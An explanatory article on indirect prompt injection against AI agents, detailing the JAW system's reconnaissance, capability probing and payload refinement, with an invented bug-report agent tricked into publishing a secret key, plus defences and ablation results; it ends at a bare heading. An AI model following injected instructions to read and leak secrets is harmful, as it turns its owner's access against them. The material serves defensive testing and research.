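# Refining prompt injection attacks with knowledge of the target agent, and what this means for testing defences

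## How untrusted text can reach an agent's tools

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in a web page, email or comment that the software will later process for someone else, and the model follows them as if its owner had written them. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, email or a programming interface. An attacker who steers an agent can use the access its owner gave it.

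What an attacker can get out of an agent depends on how its owner set it up: what text surrounds the attacker's words when they reach the model, what the model refuses to do, which tools work and where their results go. An attacker who doesn't know these details is mostly guessing. Researchers have automated the search for malicious text that works, and some newer systems first recover the details from the target. Anyone testing a defence therefore has to decide how much the simulated attacker should know, because withholding what a real attacker could find out will make the defence look stronger than it is.

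### A stranger files a bug report

In an invented example, a small software project publishes its code on a site where anyone can report a bug. The reports pile up, so the maintainer sets up an agentic workflow, an automated sequence of steps, one of which runs an agent. Each new report starts the workflow. The agent reads the report, searches the code for a likely cause, adds a label such as "crash" or "duplicate", and posts a public comment asking the reporter for any missing information.

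The maintainer gives the agent a system prompt, standing instructions that come before everything else the model receives. She also gives it tools for reading files, setting labels and posting comments. The machine that runs the agent holds a secret key, a string of characters that lets the project use a paid outside service. The agent does not need to read the key to sort bug reports, but nothing stops it from doing so.

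A stranger files a report that begins by describing a plausible crash. Further down, the stranger addresses the agent instead of the maintainer and asks it to include the key in its reply. The workflow software combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, a heading that introduces the report, and the report itself into one long text. This text is the input context, which is everything the model receives in one request. The model responds with either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. That software adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

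Suppose the model follows the stranger's passage. One tool call reads the key into the context, and a second posts a comment that contains it. The stranger then copies the key from the page. He doesn't need to break into the machine or guess a password, because the agent uses only access that the maintainer gave it. His report is the payload, the text that an attacker places where the agent will read it. The public comment is the output channel, which is any place an agent writes to or sends data to.

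The theft would have failed, even with the same payload, if the workflow had ignored reports from strangers, if the key had been stored on another machine, or if comments had required the maintainer's approval.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The maintainer's instructions and the stranger's report differ in authority, but they reach the model in the same form. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the output of tools into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The parts are separated only by special markers that show where each one begins. Developers can train a model to give more weight to some parts than to others. The trained model tends to do this, but an attacker can look for cases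 where it doesn't.

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which a passage submitted for translation redirected OpenAI's GPT-3 model to a different task. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and if a website pastes a visitor's input straight into an SQL command, a malicious visitor can write part of that command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

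*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message was not enough to separate them. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changed the model architecture. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for tokens marked as data, so the same word has a different internal form in a bug report than in a system prompt. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. However, the change does not guarantee separation, and it relies on the surrounding software to mark the right text as data.

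In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when a less privileged party tricks it into acting on that party's behalf. Designers may never be able to rule this out for language models, he argued, so they should limit what a tricked model can do. His argument rests on how current models work, and the architecture could change, as ASIDE illustrates. But for a maintainer choosing among today's models, it seems safer to assume that the trick can't be ruled out.

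### Hijacking and jailbreaking

A jailbreak makes a model break its own rules, for example by producing text that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, who controls the input and reads the output. Hijacking makes an agent misuse its legitimate access for an outsider, who controls only a fragment of the input and may never see the agent's reply.

An attacker can hijack an agent without making it break any rule. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public attack competition in which a planted email leads an assistant to mark another message as read, and the user misses a contract deadline. Marking messages as read is ordinary work for the assistant, but here it did so for the attacker rather than the user. A model that refuses every dangerous topic can therefore still be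 easy to hijack.

Hijacking is harder than jailbreaking in another respect. A jailbreak succeeds once the model writes the forbidden text, whereas a hijacked agent must choose a tool that exists, fill in the tool's inputs correctly and stay within the tool's limits. The two can overlap. If the bug-report agent's model has learned to refuse requests for secret keys, the stranger also has to get past that refusal.

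### Three layers of defence, four kinds of knowledge

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layers of defence for an agent in *Comment and Control*, which introduced the attack system JAW. Prompt-level defences are warnings in the prompt, such as a line telling the bug-report agent that reports come from strangers and may contain tricks. Model-level defences are the model's trained refusals. Code-level defences are limits that software outside the model enforces, such as a list of permitted commands or a block on certain files.

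A limit in code applies whatever the model outputs, provided that programmers put it in the right place and made no mistakes, while warnings and refusals only change what the model is likely to output. David C therefore emphasises such limits most. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Under that rule, the bug-report agent could read the public code and post a comment, as any stranger can, but it could not access the key. It would probably also lose the ability to set labels, which is part of what the maintainer wanted it for.

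An attacker may know four things about the agent, and each bears mainly on one layer.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers for the bug-report agent | Layer it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Input context | Where the report appears in the model's input, which warnings surround it, and whether software shortens or filters it first | Prompt-level |
| Safety behaviour | Which requests the model refuses, and how consistently | Model-level |
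| Permitted tools | Which tools work in practice, and within which limits | Code-level |
| Output channels | Whether comments are public, whether the agent can send web requests, and whether a filter checks what leaves | Code-level |

A capability profile records which tools an agent can actually use, within what limits, and where their output can go. The tool descriptions in the input context may cover more than the software allows, so a list copied from the prompt can mislead both attackers and testers.

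An attacker who wants to steal data needs the agent to write it somewhere he can read. If the bug-report agent reads the key but can write only to a private log, the stranger doesn't get the key, even though he has defeated the warning and the refusal. An attacker who wants to do damage, for instance by changing a file, doesn't need to receive any output.

An attacker could know the system prompt word for word and still ask for a tool that the software blocks, because the prompt may not show which tools are blocked.

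### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, but may be able to send queries and see the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

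Those definitions were developed for models that classify images or emails, and they don't fit agents well, because an agent is a model plus everything its owner has built around it. Hofer and colleagues therefore separate access to the model from knowledge of the particular target. The stranger may have no access to the model's parameters but still know the maintainer's system prompt, because she published it with her code. He would then have only black-box access to the model, but he would know the target almost as well as a white-box attacker. The experiments by Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's full design. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

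In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the attack in response to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. If the maintainer files ten well-known payloads against her own agent and all ten fail, she has learned something about those payloads, but much less about how the agent would handle a stranger who reads her warning first and writes a payload to get around it.

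Testers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. If they make ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and 50 attempts succeed in total, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 50% if each success falls in a different scenario, but only 5% if they all fall in the same five. An attacker who can file unlimited reports needs only one success, so the rate per scenario, together with the number of attempts allowed, is usually more useful to the maintainer.

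Hofer and colleagues' best automated method succeeded against GPT-5 in about 5% of attempts, and in 30% of scenarios within four tries. On these rounded figures, four tries at 5% each would succeed in at most 20% of scenarios. The two rates therefore cannot come from the same set of runs, and neither should be converted into the other.

An attack's success rate per attempt depends on whether every attempt counts or only those submitted for judging. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The rate across all attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken both.

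Participants saw the whole conversation before their injected text and knew the exact action they had to cause, though they did not see the full tool definitions. Real attackers would need reconnaissance to learn that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection. However, the agents could be more vulnerable than the results suggest, because participants stop trying when they get tired or the prize money runs out, and a more persistent attacker might succeed where they did not. The results also depend on the test for whether an attack succeeded. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply did not reveal it, so an agent that took the harmful action and then mentioned it counted as having resisted.

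### From handwritten prompts to models that rewrite them

In the first attacks, people typed malicious inputs into an application they were using. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, showed that simple handwritten inputs could replace the task an application had set for GPT-3, or make it reveal its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the application. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

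Automated attacks were first developed for jailbreaking. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method in which an attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a third program, the judge, decides whether the answer contains the forbidden content. If it does not, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new version. With at most 90 queries for each of 100 forbidden requests, PAIR obtained the content for 48% of the requests from GPT-4, 73% from Gemini Pro and none from Claude 2.1. The true rates may have been higher, because the judge was deliberately conservative. In a comparison with human annotators, it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers and missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

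*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which adds two steps to that loop. The attacking model writes several variations in each round, and an evaluating model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with about 38. Most of the gain came from the variations. With only one per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Discarding weak candidates mainly reduced the number of queries.

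Hofer and colleagues later adapted TAP to agents with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. The attacking model now received the agent's tool calls as well as its written output, and software checked whether the harmful action had taken place. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts. GCG, a white-box method that uses the model's internal gradients to choose tokens, succeeded in 24.1%. The comparison shows that an attacker can do without access to a model's parameters, given a capable model to write the payloads and a view of what the agent does in response. It does not show that such access is worthless, because Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability on a reasonable computing budget, and TAP also had the much larger GPT-5 writing its payloads. Attackers using the original PAIR and TAP did not need to learn about permitted tools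 or output channels, because their targets were chat models that could only reply with text.

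## JAW: recovering what an agent sees and can do

JAW, which Fendley and colleagues published in May 2026, starts with the target's own code, whereas PAIR and TAP start with a guess and improve it using the target's replies. It attacks agentic workflows on GitHub Actions, which runs automated steps for software projects hosted on GitHub, and on n8n, where users join ready-made steps into a process such as answering chat messages with information from a database. Before JAW writes and revises a payload, it works out whether an outsider can trigger the agent, what the model will then receive, and which tools will work. Fendley and colleagues call the whole method context-grounded evolution. A maintainer can act on the results of the initial analyses without attacking her agent.

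### What the outsider has to work with

JAW's attacker has no rights in the project. On GitHub he can open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code (a pull request), as any account holder can on a public project. On n8n he can send whatever the workflow accepts from outside, such as a chat message, a web form or an email. He can't edit the workflow, see the stored keys, change settings or approve anything on a maintainer's behalf.

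An attacker can still read a public project's workflow files, which are published with its code, so he can copy the project and run it himself. Fendley and colleagues did this for their GitHub targets. They put each workflow into a private test project, supplied made-up keys and ran it on their own machines, where they could record every request to the model and replace parts of its response. For n8n, they loaded public templates, which users normally adapt to their own needs, into isolated test installations. They didn't experiment on anyone's live project.

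Such a detailed view of the software around the model is realistic for a public project, but much less so for a company that keeps its workflow files private. Even an attacker's copy of a public project can differ from the original. For example, the real keys may have narrower permissions than the made-up ones, and the real machine may be behind a different firewall. A maintainer who runs the same analyses on her own set-up knows these details, so her results should be more accurate than the attacker's.

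### Whether an outsider can start the agent

Workflows rarely run an agent on everything that happens in a project. They contain conditions, some in the workflow file and some in scripts that the file calls. An outsider's report has to satisfy every condition between the event that starts the workflow and the step that runs the agent, and path analysis checks whether it can.

JAW first represents the workflow as a guarded workflow graph. The nodes are the events that can start the workflow, its tasks, the pieces of code inside them, and the places where paths split or rejoin. Some of the nodes are agents. JAW represents each piece of code it can't analyse, such as one the workflow downloads during the run, as a single opaque node. Each edge has a guard, which is the condition for taking it, and an update, which records any change to the workflow's variables.

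Suppose the maintainer of the bug-report agent saves money by running it only on reports with "bug" in the title. Her workflow then has three arrows: a new report starts the workflow, a short script copies the title into a variable called *summary*, and the agent starts if *summary* contains "bug".

JAW lists the routes from an outsider's event to an agent, ignoring the guards at this stage. It then follows each route and collects the guards along it:

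Φᵢ = Φᵢ₋₁ ∧ guardᵢ, starting from Φ₀ = true

Here Φᵢ is everything that must hold for the workflow to get past the i-th arrow, and ∧ means "and". JAW evaluates each guard using the values that the variables have at that point, so it needs the updates as well. In the example, the title is an unknown, *t*, because the stranger can choose it freely. Φ₁ is "the event is a new report". The second arrow has no guard, so Φ₂ is the same as Φ₁, and its update sets *summary* to *t*. The third guard checks *summary*, which now holds *t*, so Φ₃ is "the event is a new report, and *t* contains 'bug'".

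JAW gives the final formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. There are three possible results:

- **Feasible.** Some values under the outsider's control satisfy every condition, and JAW understood all the conditions that matter. Here any title containing "bug" will do.
- **Infeasible.** No such values exist. If the maintainer also required the reporter to have permission to change the code, JAW would treat the stranger's lack of permission as a fixed fact, and no choice of title could make the formula true.
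- **Unknown.** The route depends on something that JAW can't interpret, such as downloaded code or certain loops.

When a path is feasible, the solver also supplies example values that satisfy its conditions. JAW uses them to fill in a harmless test report, which it needs for the next analysis.

A feasible path isn't yet a vulnerability, since the report's text may never reach the model, or the agent may have no tools worth misusing. An unknown path can't be treated as safe until someone has read the code that the solver couldn't handle. An infeasible path is reassuring only if the maintainer's conditions test the right thing. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent in which an outsider hid text in an issue and an unsuspecting user then assigned the issue to the agent. A condition on who started the agent would not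 have helped, because the user was entitled to start it. Fendley and colleagues also consider attackers who change a report after someone has checked it, so an approval needs to cover the exact version that the agent will read.

Many maintainers have to write such conditions themselves. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 1,033 reusable workflow steps that their publishers or a keyword search had associated with AI. Only 21 had a setting that limits who may start them. That count is a little unfair, because 301 of the steps turned out not to use a language model, but when the researchers checked the ten most widely used steps by hand, only two had such a setting. Maintainers can also set it to admit everybody. TaintAWI, the researchers' detection tool, does not count a setting that admits everybody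 as protection. It does not count warnings in the prompt either, because a warning does not stop an outsider's text from reaching the model.

GitHub has its own framework for building agentic workflows, and its *Security Best Practices* gives a stricter default, under which only people with write, maintainer or administrator permission can start a workflow. The maintainer of the bug-report agent can't keep that default, because she built the agent to sort reports from strangers. She already knows that one path is feasible, so path analysis is more useful to her for finding paths she didn't intend, such as a forgotten workflow that runs a more powerful agent whenever anyone comments. The analysis is also fast enough to repeat after every change, averaging 52 seconds per workflow in the tests by Fendley and colleagues.

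### What happens to the text before the model receives it

Once JAW has a test report that starts the agent, it uses prompt provenance to recover what the workflow does to the report's text. The workflow may shorten the text, remove parts of it, or surround it with instructions. Prompt provenance finds these steps by running the workflow and following the text.

JAW puts a unique marker into each field that the outsider controls. As the workflow runs, it records which characters in each piece of text came from the outsider and what the software has done to them. For example, if the software puts a 20-character heading in front of the outsider's 40-character title, the title moves from positions 1–40 to positions 21–60. If the next step cuts the result to 50 characters, the title loses its last ten characters and occupies positions 21–50.

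Tracking text is difficult because a workflow passes it between programs in different languages, and a record kept inside one program is lost when the next one starts. JAW therefore attaches a temporary label to the text as it leaves a program. It removes the label before the next program can use the text, and restores the record. The tracking ends at the request to the model, which JAW intercepts just before the agent sends it.

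Fendley and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint on the outsider's text. Prompt shaping is what the software does to the text on its way to the agent. For example, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the company's framework rewrites HTML tags with ordinary parentheses, replaces links to unapproved sites with the word "(redacted)", and cuts off text beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines. Prompt framing is how the text is presented to the agent: the heading above it, the marks that show where it begins and ends, and any warning that it comes from an outsider.

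Software enforces the shaping, whereas a warning in the framing is only a prompt-level defence. JAW also recovers the shaping more reliably than the framing. It reads the shaping from its record of what the software did, but uses a language model to summarise the framing, and that summary could be incomplete or wrong.

An attacker wants this information to write text that survives the shaping and makes sense within the framing. A maintainer can use it to find mistakes. She may have considered the body of a report but forgotten the title, or forgotten that outsiders also choose the names of files and branches in a proposed change. Her warning may also cover only some of the outsider's text. One agent in Techzine's article received the title of a proposed change unfiltered in its system prompt, where a warning around the body of the proposal would not have covered it.

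The agent may also fetch text itself. If the workflow filters a report before starting the agent, and the agent then uses a tool to read the comments below the report, those comments are unfiltered unless the tool filters them too. Reading the workflow file may not reveal this, because the agent decides during the run what to fetch. TaintAWI follows text through the files without running anything, which suits a search across thousands of projects, but it can't show the exact request a model receives.

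Even filtering that covers every route has limits. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game", because attackers reword their payloads and maintainers who filter more aggressively start to block legitimate reports. So the maintainer should probably use provenance to find where strangers' text ends up, and rely on other measures to limit the damage it can do there.

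### Which tools really work

The request that JAW intercepts also contains descriptions of the tools the model may call. JAW collects these throughout the run because an agent can gain tools after it starts, for example by connecting to another service. The descriptions may include actions that the software doesn't allow, for instance because a tool runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

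A tester can't always find out what a tool can do by asking the agent to use it, because the model may refuse. Suppose she asks the bug-report agent to read the secret key, and it declines. She can't tell from the reply whether the software would have blocked the attempt if the model had made it. If the software would have blocked it, the key is safe from that tool however persuasive the next payload is. If not, only the model's refusal protects the key, and a differently worded request or a change of model could remove that protection.

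JAW tests the agent's software without relying on the model's decisions. The model receives a request and answers as usual, but JAW intercepts the answer and replaces it with its own tool call. The software handles this call as it would one from the model, and JAW records whether the software allowed it, denied it or returned an error. Neither the warning in the prompt nor the model's training can influence the result, so a denial must come from the code. An error is harder to interpret, because the tool may have received unsuitable input.

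The probes cover four kinds of ability: reaching the network, reading or writing files, running other programs, and acting on outside services such as GitHub. JAW also tests each tool's limits, such as which files it can read or which addresses it can contact. Because JAW concentrates on uses that would help a hijacker and doesn't try everything, finding no dangerous ability is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists.

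A flaw that Microsoft (2026) found in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action shows why each tool needs its own test. Anthropic had anticipated that outsiders might try to steal keys through the agent's shell, so it supported a sandbox for the shell and removed keys from the information available there. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach a key. Anyone who tested only the shell would have concluded that the key was well protected. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

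Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model test the action from the outside, but after an hour it had found nothing they could use. They then gave the model the action's source code and found the flaw. People also directed the second attempt closely, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The result still fits the idea behind JAW, that an attacker who studies the software around a model can find openings that outside testing would miss.

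Shortening the list of tools doesn't solve this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "inventory-only restriction" and objects that it leaves each remaining tool with broad powers. For example, removing the shell does little to protect a key that the file-reading tool can also reach.

Even an agent with no tools can cause changes, because a later step in the workflow may act on its written answer, for instance by applying whatever labels the answer contains. Wang and colleagues found that 371 of their 1,033 reusable steps made a model's output available to later steps. A maintainer therefore has to check both the agent's tool calls and how later steps use its answer.

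### The bug-report agent's profile

If applied to the invented bug-report agent, the analyses might show that the maintainer's framework also gives the model a web tool she never asked for.

| What JAW examines | Result |
|---|---|
| Path to the agent | Feasible for any stranger who puts "bug" in the title |
| Shaping of the text | Software cuts the report after 10,000 characters and removes links |
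| Framing of the text | A warning stands above the body of the report, but the title comes before the warning |
| File-reading tool | Works on the project's code, and also on the file that holds the secret key |
| Label tool | Works only with labels from a fixed list |
| Comment tool | Works with any text, and anyone can read the result |
| Web tool | The model receives a description of it, but a firewall blocks every request |

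The profile shows that an attacker can't get the key out through the web tool but can through a public comment. It also shows the maintainer that she has a serious problem, although nobody has written a payload yet. The agent can read the key and publish text, so only the warning and the model's refusals prevent a stranger from getting the key.

She should move the warning above the title, but that is the least reliable fix available. Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows a workflow to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The bug-report agent does all three. It has to read strangers' reports to do its job, and it needs comments to ask them for missing information. It never needed the key, so she should remove its access to it.

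GitHub's framework takes the same approach further. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the framework's designers assumed that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. They keep keys in separate containers that the agent can't enter. The agent can only propose a comment, and after it has finished, other software checks the kind and number of proposed changes and removes any secrets from them. Under this design, the file-reading tool in the table would no longer reach the key, and the comment tool would publish only text that had passed a check.

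A defender can also apply this kind of knowledge while the agent is running. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines every tool call just before it takes effect. The software traces which sources may have influenced the call and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. For the bug-report agent, a request to sort a report would not authorise reading a key, whoever had suggested it. On eight benchmarks, with models from three families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. It reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. After testing the system with parts removed, Li and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in security to the check on effects.

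Removing keys doesn't protect other information that the agent can read. Levi's *GitLost* reports that the security company Noma used a public issue to make an agent in GitHub's framework reveal data from the same organisation's private projects. The account is Noma's own, and the company sells protection against such attacks. A profile could easily miss this weakness. If the maintainer's file-reading tool could also open her organisation's private projects, an entry that said only "works on code" would omit the most important fact about the tool.

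## JAW: refining a payload and measuring what context adds

A maintainer can learn from a capability profile what a hijacked agent could do, but not whether an outsider can get the model to do it. JAW's last stage tests this by writing a payload, trying it on a copy of the workflow and revising it. Fendley and colleagues also ran versions of JAW that lacked some of its knowledge of the target. The comparison measures directly, though on a small scale, how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

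### Plan, verify, execute

JAW starts from the harmless test report it used to follow text through the workflow, and rewrites only the part that reaches the model. In each iteration, a language model called the mutator (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments) produces a new payload and a plan. The plan lists, in order, the tool calls the payload should lead the agent to make, along with each call's inputs, its expected effect and the output channel where its result should appear. The mutator works from the trigger conditions, the recovered input context, the capability profile, a stock of known attack strategies and a memory of earlier failures.

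JAW verifies the plan before it tries the payload. It intercepts the target model's answer and substitutes the planned calls, as it did when it probed the tools. The workflow's software then carries out the calls or blocks them. If the substituted calls don't achieve the attacker's goal, no wording of the payload can make that plan work. JAW then stores the failed plan and the reason it failed in memory, and the mutator tries again in the next iteration.

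Once a plan passes, JAW runs the whole workflow with the payload in place, and the model makes its own decisions. If the run achieves the goal, JAW stops and returns the payload with the evidence. If it doesn't, JAW checks the record of the run for whether the model refused, partly complied or fully complied, and adds this to the memory. If JAW runs out of iterations, the search ends without a result.

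The verification step is probably the most useful part of this design for a defender. It extends the earlier probes from single tools to a complete theft, so it shows whether limits in the code would stop that theft or whether only the model's behaviour would.

### Partial credit

A search needs some way to distinguish near misses from complete failures. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes why this is difficult in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the environment changes exactly as the attacker intended, so an attempt that gets one letter of an email address wrong scores zero, just as it would if the agent had refused outright.

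JAW therefore gives each failed run a progress score:

Progress = k / m

Here m is the number of tool calls in the plan. To find k, JAW counts from the start of the plan and stops at the first call that the model doesn't make or the software doesn't accept.

A plan with four calls, A, B, C and D, has m = 4. A payload that leads the model to make call A and then refuse has k = 1 and scores 0.25. One that leads it to make A, B and C correctly but get an input wrong in D has k = 3 and scores 0.75. One that produces A, C and D but skips B scores only 0.25, because the count stops at the missing call.

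The score measures how much of the plan was completed, not the probability of success or the amount of damage. If D is the call that publishes the key, the payload that scored 0.75 has leaked nothing. Scores from different plans are also hard to compare, since completing one call out of two earns the same score as completing two out of four.

JAW keeps the payloads that made some progress and builds on the one with the highest score. Ties go to the payload with the fewest unsuccessful revisions in a row, and then to the one that improved most recently. A payload stuck at 0.75 therefore outranks a new one at 0.5, however long it has been stuck. After repeated revisions without progress, JAW tells the mutator to reframe the payload or try something different, to avoid spending the whole budget on one payload that isn't improving.

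### Why a planted secret decides success

The progress score only steers the search, and a separate check decides whether an attack has worked. For theft, this check relies on made-up secrets that Fendley and colleagues stored in their copy of the workflow. JAW searches for those exact strings in places an outsider could read, such as public comments, web requests and changes to the code. It then undoes common encodings and searches again, since a thief could decode them too. For less common encodings, JAW may use a language model to write a decoding script, but the attack counts as a success only if the decoded text contains a planted secret. For other goals, JAW checks for the intended effect, such as a changed database.

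A planted secret should be too unusual to turn up by accident. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) ends each one with six random letters or digits, which allows about 2.2 billion combinations, so a match in any of the nine monitored output channels identifies a single task. The secrets sit where real credentials would be, and the paper argues that an agent can't distinguish them by their form. That seems doubtful, because each one begins with "CANARY", a common name for planted values, and a capable model might recognise the test. A maintainer who plants secrets in her own workflow should copy the format of the real ones.

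Testers can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did either, so *CredLeakBench* (2026) decides outcomes from a log of network traffic.

The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the output. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared such judges with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. Three general-purpose models recognised 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. When Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of answers that a judge had correctly called harmful, the judges reversed between 39% and 88% of those verdicts. These were small open models with an untuned prompt, and they were judging jailbreaks rather than hijackings, so the exact figures don't carry over to agents. A larger judge might do much better.

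Even a fairly good judge causes trouble in a search that continues until the judge reports success. If a judge approved 7% of failed attacks, the rate at which PAIR's judge wrongly flagged harmless answers, and its errors were independent, ten failures in a row would produce at least one false success with probability

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), for example, an attack that samples many answers and counts any hit as a success appeared to be the strongest of those compared, but it had the lowest success rate after a correction for the judge's false alarms. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

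A check for a planted secret can still miss leaks. The check in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) looks for a complete 16-character secret and undoes one common encoding once, so it would miss a leak in any other form. JAW's decoding scripts reduce this problem but don't remove it, so a match is much stronger evidence of a leak than the absence of a match is evidence that nothing leaked.

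Some harmful outcomes can't be detected by searching for a string. *MetaPI* (2026) uses a model judge only when success depends on the whole run and no fixed check can express it. It also runs each task without a payload and excludes any case that already meets the attacker's criterion. The bug-report agent needs the same precaution, because if it sometimes quotes its configuration in ordinary comments, the planted key could appear in public without an attack. The maintainer would need to fix that fault, but she shouldn't attribute it to the payload.

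### What the ablation found

Fendley and colleagues ran an ablation on JAW, removing parts of it to find out what each contributes. They tested each version on three GitHub workflows with three models, for nine workflow-model pairs. Each version had three trials per pair, with at most ten iterations per trial.

They also adapted two older methods for comparison. The first, from *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), is a jailbreaking system that collects strategies that raised a judging model's score and reuses them on new requests. The second is an evolutionary search, like the one Nasr and colleagues used, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the more promising payloads.

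The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach the attacker's goal. A dash means that no trial succeeded.

| Workflow and model | Full JAW | No capability profile | No prompt provenance | No trigger | Evolutionary search | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen workflow, Qwen-3-Max | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen workflow, Qwen-3-32b | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.7 | – | – | – |
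| Qwen workflow, Qwen-3-8b | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | – | – | – |
| Weakly limited workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0 | – | 5.7 | – | 2.7 | – |
| Weakly limited workflow, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.0 | – | 3.7 | – | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Weakly limited workflow, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7 | – | 4.0 | – | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Gemini workflow, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0 | 6.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini workflow, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0 | – | 7.0 | – | – | – |
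| Gemini workflow, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| **Pairs with a success** | **9** | **5** | **8** | **1** | **3** | **2** |

The averages appear to leave out failed trials. Evolutionary search averages 3.5 against Claude Haiku 4.5, and three whole numbers can't average 3.5, so probably only two of its three trials succeeded. All nine averages for the full system are consistent with all three trials succeeding.

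Two workflows use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and comparing them gives the clearest view of what code-level limits do. In the weakly limited workflow, both older methods reached the goal and JAW needed 2.7 iterations. In the Gemini workflow, which has stronger limits, both older methods failed and JAW needed 6.0 iterations. The workflows also differ in other ways, including the text they place around the payload, so the limits may not account for the whole difference.

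Fendley and colleagues also recorded how many iterations each method needed to get past the prompt-level and model-level defences. They counted an attack as past these defences when the model made a potentially harmful tool call with sensitive information. In the Gemini workflow, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 1.3 iterations against both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, while JAW needed 1.3 and 1.0 respectively. A test that measured only this would have found little difference between the two methods, although AutoDAN-Turbo never obtained a secret in that workflow.

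### How much each kind of knowledge explains

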